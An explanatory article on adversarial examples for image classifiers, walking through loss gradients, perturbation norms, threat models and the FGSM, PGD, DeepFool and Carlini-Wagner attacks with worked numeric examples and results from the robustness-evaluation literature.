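# Attacks on neural networks, and why adversarial training blunts them without guaranteeing robustness

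## What is an adversarial example, and what does an attack on a single input try to do?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the correct answer has not changed. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?* (Goodfellow and Papernot, 2017) introduces the subject with a well-known example, a photograph of a panda. A small, calculated change to the pixels makes a neural network label the photograph a gibbon with high confidence, though a person still sees a panda. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights. Researchers have also found adversarial examples for speech recognisers and malware detectors, but most of the methods come from work on image classifiers.

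An attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. Adversarial training runs an attack during training and teaches the network the correct label for whatever the attack finds. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) counts adversarial training among the most promising defences, but notes that the field has a history of weakly tested defences that stronger attacks later broke. Both the promise of adversarial training and the failure of those defences depend a lot on what an attack computes and what it usually cannot compute.

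### From pixels to a loss

The experiments repeatedly use three image datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, each 28 by 28 pixels. CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and ships. ImageNet, in its usual form, contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 by 32 pixels with a red, a green and a blue value each, which makes 3,072 numbers. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the range runs from 0 to 1. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the network turns the list x into one score per class. These scores z are the logits. A function called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1:

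$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The network's label is the class with the highest probability. Suppose a toy network has three classes, cat, dog and frog, and a picture of a cat produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. The probabilities are then 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%, so the label is "cat".

Training needs a single number that measures how badly the network did, usually the cross-entropy loss for classifiers, L = −ln p_y, where y is the correct class. For the cat above, the loss is 0.17. If a small change to the picture moves the logits to 2.5, 3 and 1, the probability of "cat" drops to 35%, the loss rises to about 1.06 and the label becomes "dog".

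The loss only partly determines whether the predicted label is correct. A loss below 0.69 (ln 2) means the correct class has more than half the probability, so the label must be right. With ten classes, a loss above 2.30 (ln 10) means the correct class has less than a tenth of the probability, so some other class must have a higher probability and the label must be wrong. Between these values, the label can be right or wrong. Attackers still work with the loss because it changes smoothly as the pixels change, whereas the label stays the same until it changes abruptly.

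Because the loss changes smoothly, it has a gradient, which can be taken with respect to the weights or the input. Training keeps the images fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the weights to adjust each weight so that the loss falls. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input, written ∇ₓL(θ, x, y), where θ denotes the weights. For a CIFAR-10 image, this gradient has 3,072 entries, one for each number in the image. Each entry is the rate at which the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. Close to this image, the gradient therefore shows which numbers to raise and which to lower to increase the loss.

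### How small is small?

The attacker adds a perturbation, δ, to the input x, so the network receives x + δ. The budget, ε, is the maximum size of the perturbation. Three norms are commonly used to measure that size. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, and the ℓ0 norm, which is not strictly a norm, is the number of pixels changed.

For CIFAR-10, a common budget is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. Each of an image's 3,072 color values may move by up to 8 of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest, about 3% of the range. A red value of 120 can end anywhere from 112 to 128. This is a small change to one value, but the attacker can change all of them at once and choose whether to raise or lower each one. If values move only in whole steps, each has 17 options, so 17³⁰⁷², or roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰, images are within the budget for a single original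 (fewer if some of its values are close to 0 or 255).

The choice of norm changes what counts as small. Compare two perturbations of the same CIFAR-10 image:

| Perturbation | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every value shifted by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 1,024 |
| One pixel turned from black to white | 1 | 1.73 | 1 |

They have almost the same Euclidean length but differ greatly by the other two measures. A claim that a network is robust "at ε = 0.5" is therefore meaningful only if the norm is specified.

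A perturbation budget also means little without the dataset. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) points out that people can often still read an MNIST digit under ℓ∞ noise of 0.3, while noise of 0.2 makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, the attacker can turn every image into the same flat grey, and no classifier can do better than guess. A budget therefore has to stay well within the range where the correct label clearly still applies, or the attack's result is no longer an adversarial example.

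Nobody in this literature seems to think that these norms capture what people see as similar, and Carlini and Wagner say that no distance measure does so perfectly. The case for using them is that they let researchers define robustness and, in principle, compute it. Carlini and colleagues add that a network that fails against small norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers. A network that withstands those changes may still fail against such attackers.

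### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model, which includes the norm and budget, should state what the attacker may change and by how much, what they know about the network, and what their goal is. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label chosen beforehand. Any targeted success is also an untargeted one, so untargeted success should be easier. But Carlini and colleagues observe that trying each wrong class in turn sometimes gives better results than one direct untargeted run, which means the direct run does not always find the best adversarial example available.

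A white-box attacker knows the network's weights and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs to the network and look at the outputs, or develop the attack on a substitute network. NIST uses "gray-box" for the many cases in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) complain in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that papers use the same terms for slightly different threat models.

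Carlini and colleagues justify giving the attacker white-box access by citing Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a designer should assume the enemy knows how the system works. A network that withstands every white-box attacker also withstands attackers who know less, but the reverse does not follow.

### Two ways to pose the problem

Given one image x with correct label y, the attacker can fix the budget and ask for the worst result within it:

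$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Or the attacker can fix the result and ask for the smallest perturbation that achieves it, with C standing for the label that the network assigns:

$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(x+\delta) \neq y$$

In both problems, x + δ must remain a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. For a targeted attack with target t, the attacker lowers the loss for t in the first problem instead of raising the loss for y, and the condition in the second problem becomes C(x + δ) = t.

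An exact answer to the second problem would determine whether an image is safe at any given budget. If the smallest perturbation that changes the image's label has size 0.02, the image is safe at a budget of 0.01 and unsafe at 0.03. The first problem covers only one budget at a time, but it fits easily into training, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) built their version of adversarial training around it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Exact answers to either problem are usually infeasible to compute for networks of useful size. The loss has many separate peaks as a function of δ, and finding one doesn't show whether a higher one exists.

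Both problems date from 2013, when two groups independently arrived at adversarial examples for neural networks. NIST traces earlier adversarial examples, for simple linear spam filters, to 2004. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (a 2013 conference paper, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues limited how far an input could be changed and used gradients to minimize a classifier's "malicious" score within that limit. They altered a handwritten 3 until a linear classifier labelled it a 7. They also attacked detectors of malicious PDF files, where an attacker can easily add keywords but can hardly remove any. A linear detector almost always failed after five to ten additions.

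In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that would make a deep image classifier give an image a chosen wrong label. They made a network label a range of quite different pictures "ostrich". On MNIST, a network's accuracy was 0% on images with tiny adversarial perturbations, but still 51% on images with random noise so much larger that the digits were hard to read. The direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size, and random noise seldom has a direction that fools the network.

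That paper introduced the term "adversarial example", which Goodfellow (2018), one of its co-authors, says he coined. He says the field has no standard definition and prefers one that covers any input an attacker designs to cause a mistake, without requiring the perturbation to be small. Nearly all the measurements use the narrower definition, which sets a budget for the perturbation's size, as measured by a norm.

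### One input, one algorithm

The attacks described so far are single-example attacks, which compute a new perturbation for each input against a fixed network. A universal perturbation is instead one pattern that makes the network mislabel most images. An individual attack is one algorithm with its settings, however many inputs it is run on, as opposed to a collection of algorithms or every attack that anyone could devise. A researcher who runs one individual attack on a test set of 10,000 images therefore solves 10,000 single-example problems.

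Clean accuracy is the share of test images that a network labels correctly with no attacker present. Robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under a stated attack and budget. In *Evasion Attacks*, Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026) give a small example using an MNIST network that was trained in the ordinary way and has a clean accuracy of 98.63%. They ran two individual attacks on it in the ℓ∞ norm, FGSM and PGD. FGSM takes one step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient, and PGD takes many small steps.

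| Budget ε | Accuracy under FGSM | Accuracy under PGD | Images that survived FGSM but not PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95.03% | 93.90% | at least 113 |
| 0.10 | 84.62% | 75.14% | at least 948 |
| 0.15 | 60.20% | 32.47% | at least 2,773 |
| 0.20 | 27.89% | 6.02% | at least 2,187 |

At ε = 0.15, the network's accuracy looks passable under FGSM but poor under PGD. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so at least 2,773 of those the network classified correctly under FGSM had an adversarial example within the same ε.

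Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend counting an image as robust only if every available attack fails on it. Suppose two attacks each succeed on 40 of 100 images, with 10 images in common. Robust accuracy is 60% against either attack alone, but both attacks fail on only 30 images, so the model's robust accuracy is at most 30%.

### Why a failed attack proves so little

Anyone can check a successful attack by feeding the perturbed image to the network and measuring δ. When an attack fails, either no adversarial example exists within the budget or the search missed one, and the failure alone doesn't show which. Accuracy measured under any attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a better attack can only lower that bound.

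Testing gives the wrong kind of bound for security. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017) explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that testers who find n inputs on which a system fails know that at least n such inputs exist, but an engineer wants to know that at most n do. They quote the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra: "testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs." An upper bound on failures requires a proof. Certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a proof rules out every adversarial example within the budget, provides such a bound.

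The attacker also has an easier task than the defender. An attacker targeting a CIFAR-10 network at 8/255 needs to find only one misclassified image among those 10³⁷⁸⁰ or so, while the defender needs the network to classify all of them correctly. Random sampling barely helps the defender. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing a failure. A directed search does far better, but Mądry and colleagues, who had more confidence in their attack than most, conceded that one can never be certain an attack has found the worst case.

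The PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues already contained an example of this. Neural networks looked much more robust than the other detectors under a plain gradient attack, because a network's score hardly changed far from the boundary between "malicious" and "legitimate". The gradient there was close to zero, so for many files the search stalled after a few steps or never started. Biggio and colleagues then added a term to the attack's objective that favoured changes making each malicious file more like legitimate ones. This gave the search a usable gradient, and it evaded the same kind of network markedly more often.

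## How do gradient attacks work, from one step to PGD?

Gradient attacks build on the problem of fooling a linear classifier, which has an exact solution. A linear classifier multiplies each number in an image by a fixed weight, then adds the products and a constant to get a score, w·x + b. Suppose a positive score means "dog" and a negative one means "cat". The attacker has a picture of a cat and wants to raise its score as far as an ℓ∞ budget of ε allows.

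A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. Each δᵢ can lie anywhere between −ε and ε whatever the others are, so the attacker can maximise each product separately. The product is largest, at ε|wᵢ|, when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as wᵢ. The worst perturbation is therefore δ = ε sign(w), and it raises the score by

$$w\cdot\delta = \varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon\|w\|_1$$

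A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers. If every weight is 0.01 or −0.01, the weights' absolute values add up to 30.72, so with ε = 8/255, shifting each number by ε in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by about 0.96. If the attacker picks each sign at random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the typical shift is ε × 0.01 × √3072, or about 0.017. For a cat picture with a score of −0.5, the first perturbation changes the classification to "dog" and the second barely changes the score, although both perturbations have the same size in every norm.

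The gap widens as images get larger, because the worst-case shift grows with the number of inputs, while the random shift grows only with the square root of that number. With weights of the same size, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels gives a worst-case shift of about 47 and a random shift of about 0.12.

### One step: the fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used this argument in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to explain why neural networks have adversarial examples. They argued that networks are too linear, partly because designers choose components that behave almost linearly to make training easier. Earlier explanations had blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks.

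If the loss is close to linear around an image, then

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\cdot\delta$$

The gradient now plays the part of the weights w, so the best perturbation within the budget is

$$\delta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

This is the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM. It needs one pass forward through the network to compute the loss and one pass back to compute the gradient. The panda image that was misclassified as a gibbon was an FGSM example with ε = 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest difference an ordinary image file can record.

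For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, FGSM finds the true worst-case perturbation. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%. For deep networks, FGSM only approximates the worst case, but at the same ε it still made one mislabel 89.4% of perturbed MNIST digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

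Researchers dispute how far linearity explains adversarial examples. Many networks are exactly linear within each of many small regions of the input space, but the slope changes from one region to the next. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that a line in the FGSM direction crosses more of these regions than a line in a random direction, and concludes that this "falsifies" the linear explanation's basic assumption. The finding rules out exact linearity, but a count of regions doesn't show how much the slope changes between them, and FGSM can work as long as most of the gradient's signs stay correct. Stronger evidence against the linear explanation is that Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that point against the gradient at the original image, a direction in which a linear loss would fall. Linearity probably explains why an attack as crude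 as FGSM succeeds so often, but some adversarial examples need another explanation.

### Why one big step can miss

Carlini and colleagues point out that FGSM was a demonstration of linearity and never a serious test of robustness. Its weakness shows up as soon as the loss bends. Imagine an image with a single adjustable number and a budget of 1. Moving that number by δ changes the loss by

$$L(\delta) = \delta(0.8-\delta)$$

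and the network gives a wrong label wherever L is above 0.15, which is the case for δ between 0.3 and 0.5. At δ = 0 the slope is 0.8, so FGSM spends the whole budget in the positive direction and lands on δ = 1. There L = −0.2, which means that the correct class has a higher probability than it had before the attack.

The attack can also take steps of 0.2 and recompute the slope after each one. The first step reaches δ = 0.2, where L = 0.12. The second reaches δ = 0.4, where L = 0.16 and the predicted label is wrong.

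FGSM would have succeeded with a budget of 0.4, even though a budget of 1 allows all the same perturbations. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* (2026) describes the general fault as FGSM moving by a fixed amount ε, which leaves the inside of the allowed set unexplored.

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio introduced the remedy of repeating the signed step with a small step size α and clipping the result to the budget each time. They moved each colour value by 1 out of 255 per step. For a budget of 8 they took ten steps, which was enough to reach the edge of the allowed set and needed little computing.

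In a test on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, FGSM halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but larger budgets made little further difference until ε reached 32. The iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM at every budget below 48. A targeted version, aimed at the class that the network rates least likely, made the network misclassify most images at fairly small budgets.

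### PGD, line by line

Projected gradient descent (PGD) adds random starting points to the iterative method. The "descent" in its name is on the negative of the loss, which amounts to climbing the loss. In the ℓ∞ norm, the algorithm runs as follows:

1. Choose each entry of a starting perturbation δ₀ at random between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, x + δₜ.
3. Add α to each entry of δₜ where the gradient is positive, and subtract α where it is negative.
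4. Project the result back into the allowed set: cut any entry beyond ±ε back to that limit, and any pixel value outside the range from 0 to 1 back to 0 or 1.
5. Repeat lines 2 to 4 for a fixed number of steps.
6. Restart from a new random perturbation as often as time permits, and count the attack as successful if any run succeeds.

Lines 2 to 4 make up one update, where Π stands for the projection:

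$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\Big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Suppose a pixel has a red value of 120, with a budget of 8 and steps of 2, all on the scale from 0 to 255. If the random start puts the value at 125, two steps with a positive gradient take it to 127 and then 129, and the projection returns it to 128, the highest value the budget allows. If the gradient later turns negative, the value can move back to 126. FGSM can't make this correction because it takes only one step.

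An attacker who checks the label only after the last step can miss a successful attack. In the one-dimensional example, a search that starts from zero with steps of 0.45 alternates between δ = 0.45, where the attack succeeds, and δ = 0, where it fails, so checking only the last of an even number of steps would record a failure. The evaluation described in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) avoids this by checking the label at every step of every restart.

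The signed step applies the linear-model answer to a small box around the current image. Mądry and colleagues chose it because it makes the step size easier to set, since every value moves by α whether its gradient is large or tiny. But the fixed step size also means the search can't settle on a peak. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) note in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* that signed steps can fail to converge even on simple problems with a single optimum.

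### The ℓ2 version

With a budget on Euclidean length, the attacker no longer gains by moving every value equally. For the linear model, the best perturbation points along the weights themselves, δ = εw/‖w‖₂, and shifts the score by ε‖w‖₂. The one-step attack on a network puts the gradient in place of w, and the iterative attack takes steps of length α:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta_t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\|_2}\right)$$

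For an image with only two pixel values, whose gradients are 3 and −4, the ℓ∞ step is (α, −α) and the ℓ2 step is (0.6α, −0.8α). The ℓ2 projection is also different. If the ℓ2 length of δ exceeds ε, the algorithm shrinks all of its entries by the same factor until the length is ε. It still keeps pixel values within their range.

### How large a step, and how many?

A step that is too large can keep jumping over the peak indefinitely. In the one-dimensional example, steps of 0.6 from zero alternate between 0 and 0.6, and neither point is adversarial. Steps of 0.01 would take 31 steps to reach an adversarial point, so an attacker who stopped after ten would have reached only δ = 0.1.

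In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) found that ten-step PGD was weaker than FGSM against a neural network that classified records of internet traffic as normal or hostile. They averaged the network's accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations of each feature, so lower accuracy means a stronger attack.

| Attack | Farthest that ten steps (or FGSM's one) can move a feature | Average accuracy |
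|---|---|---|
| PGD, α = 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, α = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, α = 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| FGSM | 0.30 | 0.713 |
| PGD, α = 0.05 | 0.30 (the limit) | 0.679 |
| PGD, α = 0.10 | 0.30 (the limit) | 0.674 |

Rajhans and Khawarev think the effect is specific to tabular data with rescaled features. The middle column suggests a simpler reason that would apply to images too. PGD's steps were too small and too few to use all of the larger budgets, whereas FGSM always used the full budget.

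A sensible minimum for the total length of the steps is a little more than 2ε, the width of the allowed set. In their ℓ2 tests, Mądry and colleagues took 100 steps of 2.5ε/100, so a search could reach the boundary from any starting point and still move along it. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to see whether the attack succeeds more often. If it does, the original number was too small. They also say that if an iterative attack does worse than a one-step attack, the iterative attack probably contains a mistake.

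Typical settings haven't changed much. *MemLoss* (2025) uses 40 steps of 0.01 and five restarts for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, used 20 steps of ε/4 and three restarts on small pictures of clothing, and the average loss levelled off before the last step. Undefended networks usually failed at the first step, so the later steps matter mostly for networks with some resistance. To avoid relying on one step size, *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation* (2026) runs ten-step PGD from five starts with steps of ε/4 and again with ε/10, adds a one-step attack, and keeps the most damaging result.

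### Local maxima and restarts

Even with well-chosen steps, PGD only climbs to a nearby peak. Suppose the one-dimensional loss had a second peak at δ = −0.7, high enough to change the label, and the peak at 0.4 were too low to change it. A search from zero would move right, because the loss increases in that direction, and would stop at 0.4. A random start might land where the slope leads to −0.7 instead.

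This matters in practice if some peaks are much higher than others. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times on each of several MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The peaks it found were far apart but had very similar losses, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would find much better peaks than PGD, and called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary (one that uses gradients but no higher derivatives).

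Other networks have much rougher loss surfaces. In *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) examined an MNIST network trained with logit squeezing, which discourages large logits. Its accuracy was 70.6% under PGD at ε = 0.3 with the usual 40 steps of 0.01. Using 200 steps of about 0.2 lowered it to 39.0%, and adding 10,000 restarts lowered it to 5.0%. For some images, only rare starting points led to a high loss. If one start in a thousand works, ten restarts have about a 1% chance of including one that works, while 10,000 restarts almost certainly will.

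An adversarially trained network lost far less accuracy under the same three attacks, falling from 95.2% to 92.7% to 88.0%. The stronger attacks were still PGD, so these results don't refute the conjecture, but they do show that a single run at default settings is weak evidence of robustness.

Adding steps to an attack doesn't replace running it from more starting points. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) reports that a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy under attack fell only from 57.4% to 57.2% when the attack used 100 steps from one start. With 100 steps and 1,000 restarts, accuracy was 52.9% on a sample of 1,000 images.

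### Momentum

Another way past a poor peak is to remember earlier gradients. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, keep a running total g, in which μ controls how quickly old gradients fade, and step in the direction of its signs:

$$g_{t+1} = \mu g_t + \frac{\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)}{\|\nabla_x L(\theta, x+\delta_t, y)\|_1}, \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \Pi\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(g_{t+1})\big)$$

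In one dimension, each new term is +1 or −1. With μ = 1, three +1 terms in a row raise g from 0 to 3. If the next two terms are −1, g falls to 1 and is still positive, so the search keeps moving in the same direction and can cross a small dip.

Adding momentum to the iterative method doesn't necessarily help an attacker who has the network's gradients. On one ImageNet network, Dong and colleagues fooled 72.3% of images with FGSM and 100% with the iterative method, so momentum could not improve the result. Momentum helped mainly when they used the perturbed images against other networks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) advises that testing with the iterative method, PGD and the momentum variant reveals little more than testing with one of them, because the three are so similar.

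More recent variants change how the step size is set. Tao and colleagues replace the sign with a scaling based on past momentum. They prove that their attack converges on convex problems, but a network's loss is not convex. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, blamed many of PGD's failures on its fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss. Their Auto-PGD automatically shortens its steps when progress stalls.

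All of these attacks need gradients that point toward misclassified inputs. Mądry and colleagues saw ℓ2 PGD fail on one of their MNIST networks even at a budget of 4.5, which allowed perturbations large enough to change what digit a person would see. A gradient-free attack that used only the network's predicted labels succeeded with much smaller perturbations.

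## How do Carlini-Wagner and other minimum-distance attacks work?

A minimum-distance attack looks for the smallest perturbation that produces a wrong label, whereas PGD works within a fixed budget. For a linear classifier, the minimum-distance problem also has an exact solution.

Imagine an image with only two pixel values and a classifier with two classes. The classifier labels the image correctly because the correct class's logit is 1 higher than the other's. Raising the first value by δ₁ and the second by δ₂ changes the gap between the logits to

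$$g(\delta) = 1 - 3\delta_1 - 4\delta_2$$

The gap closes fastest in the direction w = (3, 4). This vector has Euclidean length 5, so the gap shrinks by 5 for each unit of distance. The nearest point where the classes tie is therefore 0.2 away, at δ = (0.12, 0.16). In the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest perturbation raises both values by 1/7, or about 0.143. In the ℓ0 norm, changing one pixel is enough, such as raising the second value by 0.25.

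A network's logits are nonlinear functions of its input, so the attacker has to search for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification. The requirement that the label be wrong provides no gradient to guide the search, so each attack needs a smooth substitute for it.

### L-BFGS, JSMA and DeepFool

Szegedy and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty. To reach a target class t, they minimised

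$$c\,\|\delta\|_2^2 + L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, t)$$

for a range of values of c and kept the closest adversarial example. The attack takes its name from L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates curvature from recent gradients and can keep every pixel value between 0 and 1.

The saliency-map attack (JSMA) by Papernot and colleagues tries to change as few pixels as possible. As Carlini and Wagner describe it, JSMA uses gradients to estimate, for every pair of pixels, how much changing both would raise the target class's logit and lower the sum of the other logits. It changes the pair with the best combination of the two effects and repeats. Searching every pair is feasible for an MNIST digit, but for colour photographs of 299 by 299 pixels each step would take about 2³⁶ (69 billion) operations.

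Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, apply the linear solution repeatedly. In the notation of *Detecting Adversarial Examples in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), slightly simplified, each step is

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \frac{|g(x_k)|}{\|w_k\|_2^2}\,w_k$$

where g is the logit gap at the current image and wₖ is the direction in which it closes fastest. In the two-pixel example, the step is (3, 4)/25 = (0.12, 0.16), the exact answer. With more classes, DeepFool heads for the class whose boundary seems nearest. A class that trails by 2 but gains 20 per unit of distance is only 0.1 away, closer than one that trails by 1 and gains 5.

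DeepFool stops at the first misclassified image it reaches, and *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that it is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool's perturbations had an average length of 0.85, while those from Carlini and Wagner's attack, which tries each wrong class in turn, averaged 0.17. Testing with DeepFool alone would have made the network look five times as robust.

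### The Carlini-Wagner objective

Carlini and Wagner also used a penalty, but based it on logits. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

With κ = 0, f is the highest other logit minus the target's logit, or zero if the target's logit is at least as high. While f is zero, the attack minimizes only the distance term.

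The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. In the two-pixel example, let r be the distance moved along w. The attack then minimises

$$r^2 + c\,\max(1-5r,\,0)$$

Before the boundary, the distance term rises at a rate of 2r and the penalty falls at a rate of 5c, so the rates are equal at r = 2.5c. With c = 0.04, the minimum is at r = 0.1, where half the gap remains and the label is still correct. The minimum reaches the boundary at r = 0.2 only when c is at least 0.08.

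The required c depends on the network and the image. For a linear gap, it is twice the gap divided by the squared length of w. If every logit in the example were ten times as large, the boundary would stay in the same place, but the required c would drop from 0.08 to 0.008.

Any c above 0.08 has its minimum at exactly 0.2, but a large c can make the search overshoot it. With c = 0.1, gradient descent from r = 0 with a step size of 0.1 crosses the boundary on the eighth step, at r = 0.208. With c = 1, the first step lands at r = 0.5, which is 2.5 times the distance to the boundary. On a linear model, the distance term pulls the search back, but on a network the search may already have reached a different, more distant part of the boundary.

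On MNIST, as expected, the attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1, and with c above 1 it always succeeded but found larger perturbations. Carlini and Wagner therefore use a binary search for the smallest c that works, lowering it after a success and raising it after a failure. In 70% of cases, the resulting perturbation was within 5% of the smallest that any c gave, and in 98% it was within 30%.

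The margin κ sets how far the wrong class must lead. With κ = 0.5, the search in the example continues until the wrong class leads by 0.5, at r = 0.3. This perturbation is larger than a change of label requires, but examples with a larger margin are more likely to fool other networks too.

### Keeping the pixels valid

An optimiser can easily push a pixel value below 0 or above 1. Clipping the value after each step interferes with optimisers that use momentum, because it changes the value without updating the momentum. Clipping inside the objective creates flat regions, where a value far out of range has no gradient to bring it back.

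Carlini and Wagner avoid both problems by searching over a new variable u for each pixel value:

$$x_i+\delta_i = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh(u_i)+1\big)$$

Tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value stays between 0 and 1 however the optimiser changes u. For example, u = 0 gives 0.5, u = 1 gives 0.88 and u = 3 gives 0.998.

Carlini and Wagner chose Adam for the search, an optimiser that combines momentum with a separate step size for each variable. Plain gradient descent and gradient descent with momentum found equally good solutions but took much longer. They also suggest starting from several random points, each no farther from the original input than the closest adversarial example found so far.

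Finally, the attack rounds each pixel value to one of the 256 levels an image file can store. Rounding can undo a small perturbation. If it does, the attack adjusts one pixel value at a time until the image is adversarial again. This repair never failed in Carlini and Wagner's tests.

### Seven ways to measure a miss

The penalty f could take many forms. Carlini and Wagner compared seven on 1,000 MNIST cases. These are the results for randomly chosen target classes with the tanh method:

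| What the penalty is based on | Success rate | Average ℓ2 distance of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss for the target | 100% | 4.35 |
| Gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.22 |
| Smoothed gap between probabilities | 44% | 3.47 |
| How far the target's probability is below 0.5 | 55% | 4.03 |
| Logarithm of the target's probability | 100% | 3.58 |
| Gap between logits | 100% | 3.47 |
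| Smoothed gap between logits | 100% | 3.53 |

Carlini and Wagner report a factor of three difference between the best and worst objectives, and name cross-entropy, until then the usual choice, as the worst. Their table doesn't quite support that ranking. Attacks using cross-entropy always succeeded, with perturbations about 25% larger than those for the logit gap, whereas attacks using three of the probability-based penalties failed about half the time. Some differences exceed a factor of three, but they involve those same penalties when the attack clips pixels after each step.

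Probabilities are poorly suited to guiding the search because, when a network is confident, softmax makes the target's probability barely respond to small changes in the image. Carlini and Wagner measured an average gradient of about one millionth at the original image and one half at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c, the weight on misclassification relative to distance, that is large enough to start the search is therefore far too large near the boundary.

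Cross-entropy has another drawback. It keeps falling as the wrong class gains confidence, so in the two-pixel example the attack settles at the right distance, 0.2, only if c is exactly 0.16. If c is 1, it settles at about 0.485. With the logit gap, any c above its threshold gives the right distance, provided the search doesn't overshoot.

### The ℓ0 and ℓ∞ versions

The number of changed pixels has no useful gradient, so the ℓ0 attack runs the ℓ2 attack repeatedly on fewer and fewer pixels. After each run, it estimates how much each pixel's change contributed to the misclassification and fixes the pixel that contributed least at its original value. It stops when the ℓ2 attack fails on the remaining pixels.

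In the two-pixel example, the first run changes the pixels by 0.12 and 0.16. The first pixel contributes less (3 × 0.12 = 0.36) than the second (4 × 0.16 = 0.64), so the attack restores the first pixel and runs again. The second pixel now has to move by 0.25. JSMA instead starts with no changed pixels and adds them. For random targets on MNIST, Carlini and Wagner's attack changed 16 pixels on average, while the better of two JSMA variants changed 45.

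The ℓ∞ norm has a different problem. It depends only on the largest change, so gradient descent reduces that change while another grows, and the search swings back and forth between them. The ℓ∞ attack instead penalises every change larger than a threshold τ. It starts with τ = 1 and multiplies τ by 0.9 each time all the changes are below τ. In the example, the attack can still succeed at τ = 0.150 but not at 0.135, since the true minimum is 0.143.

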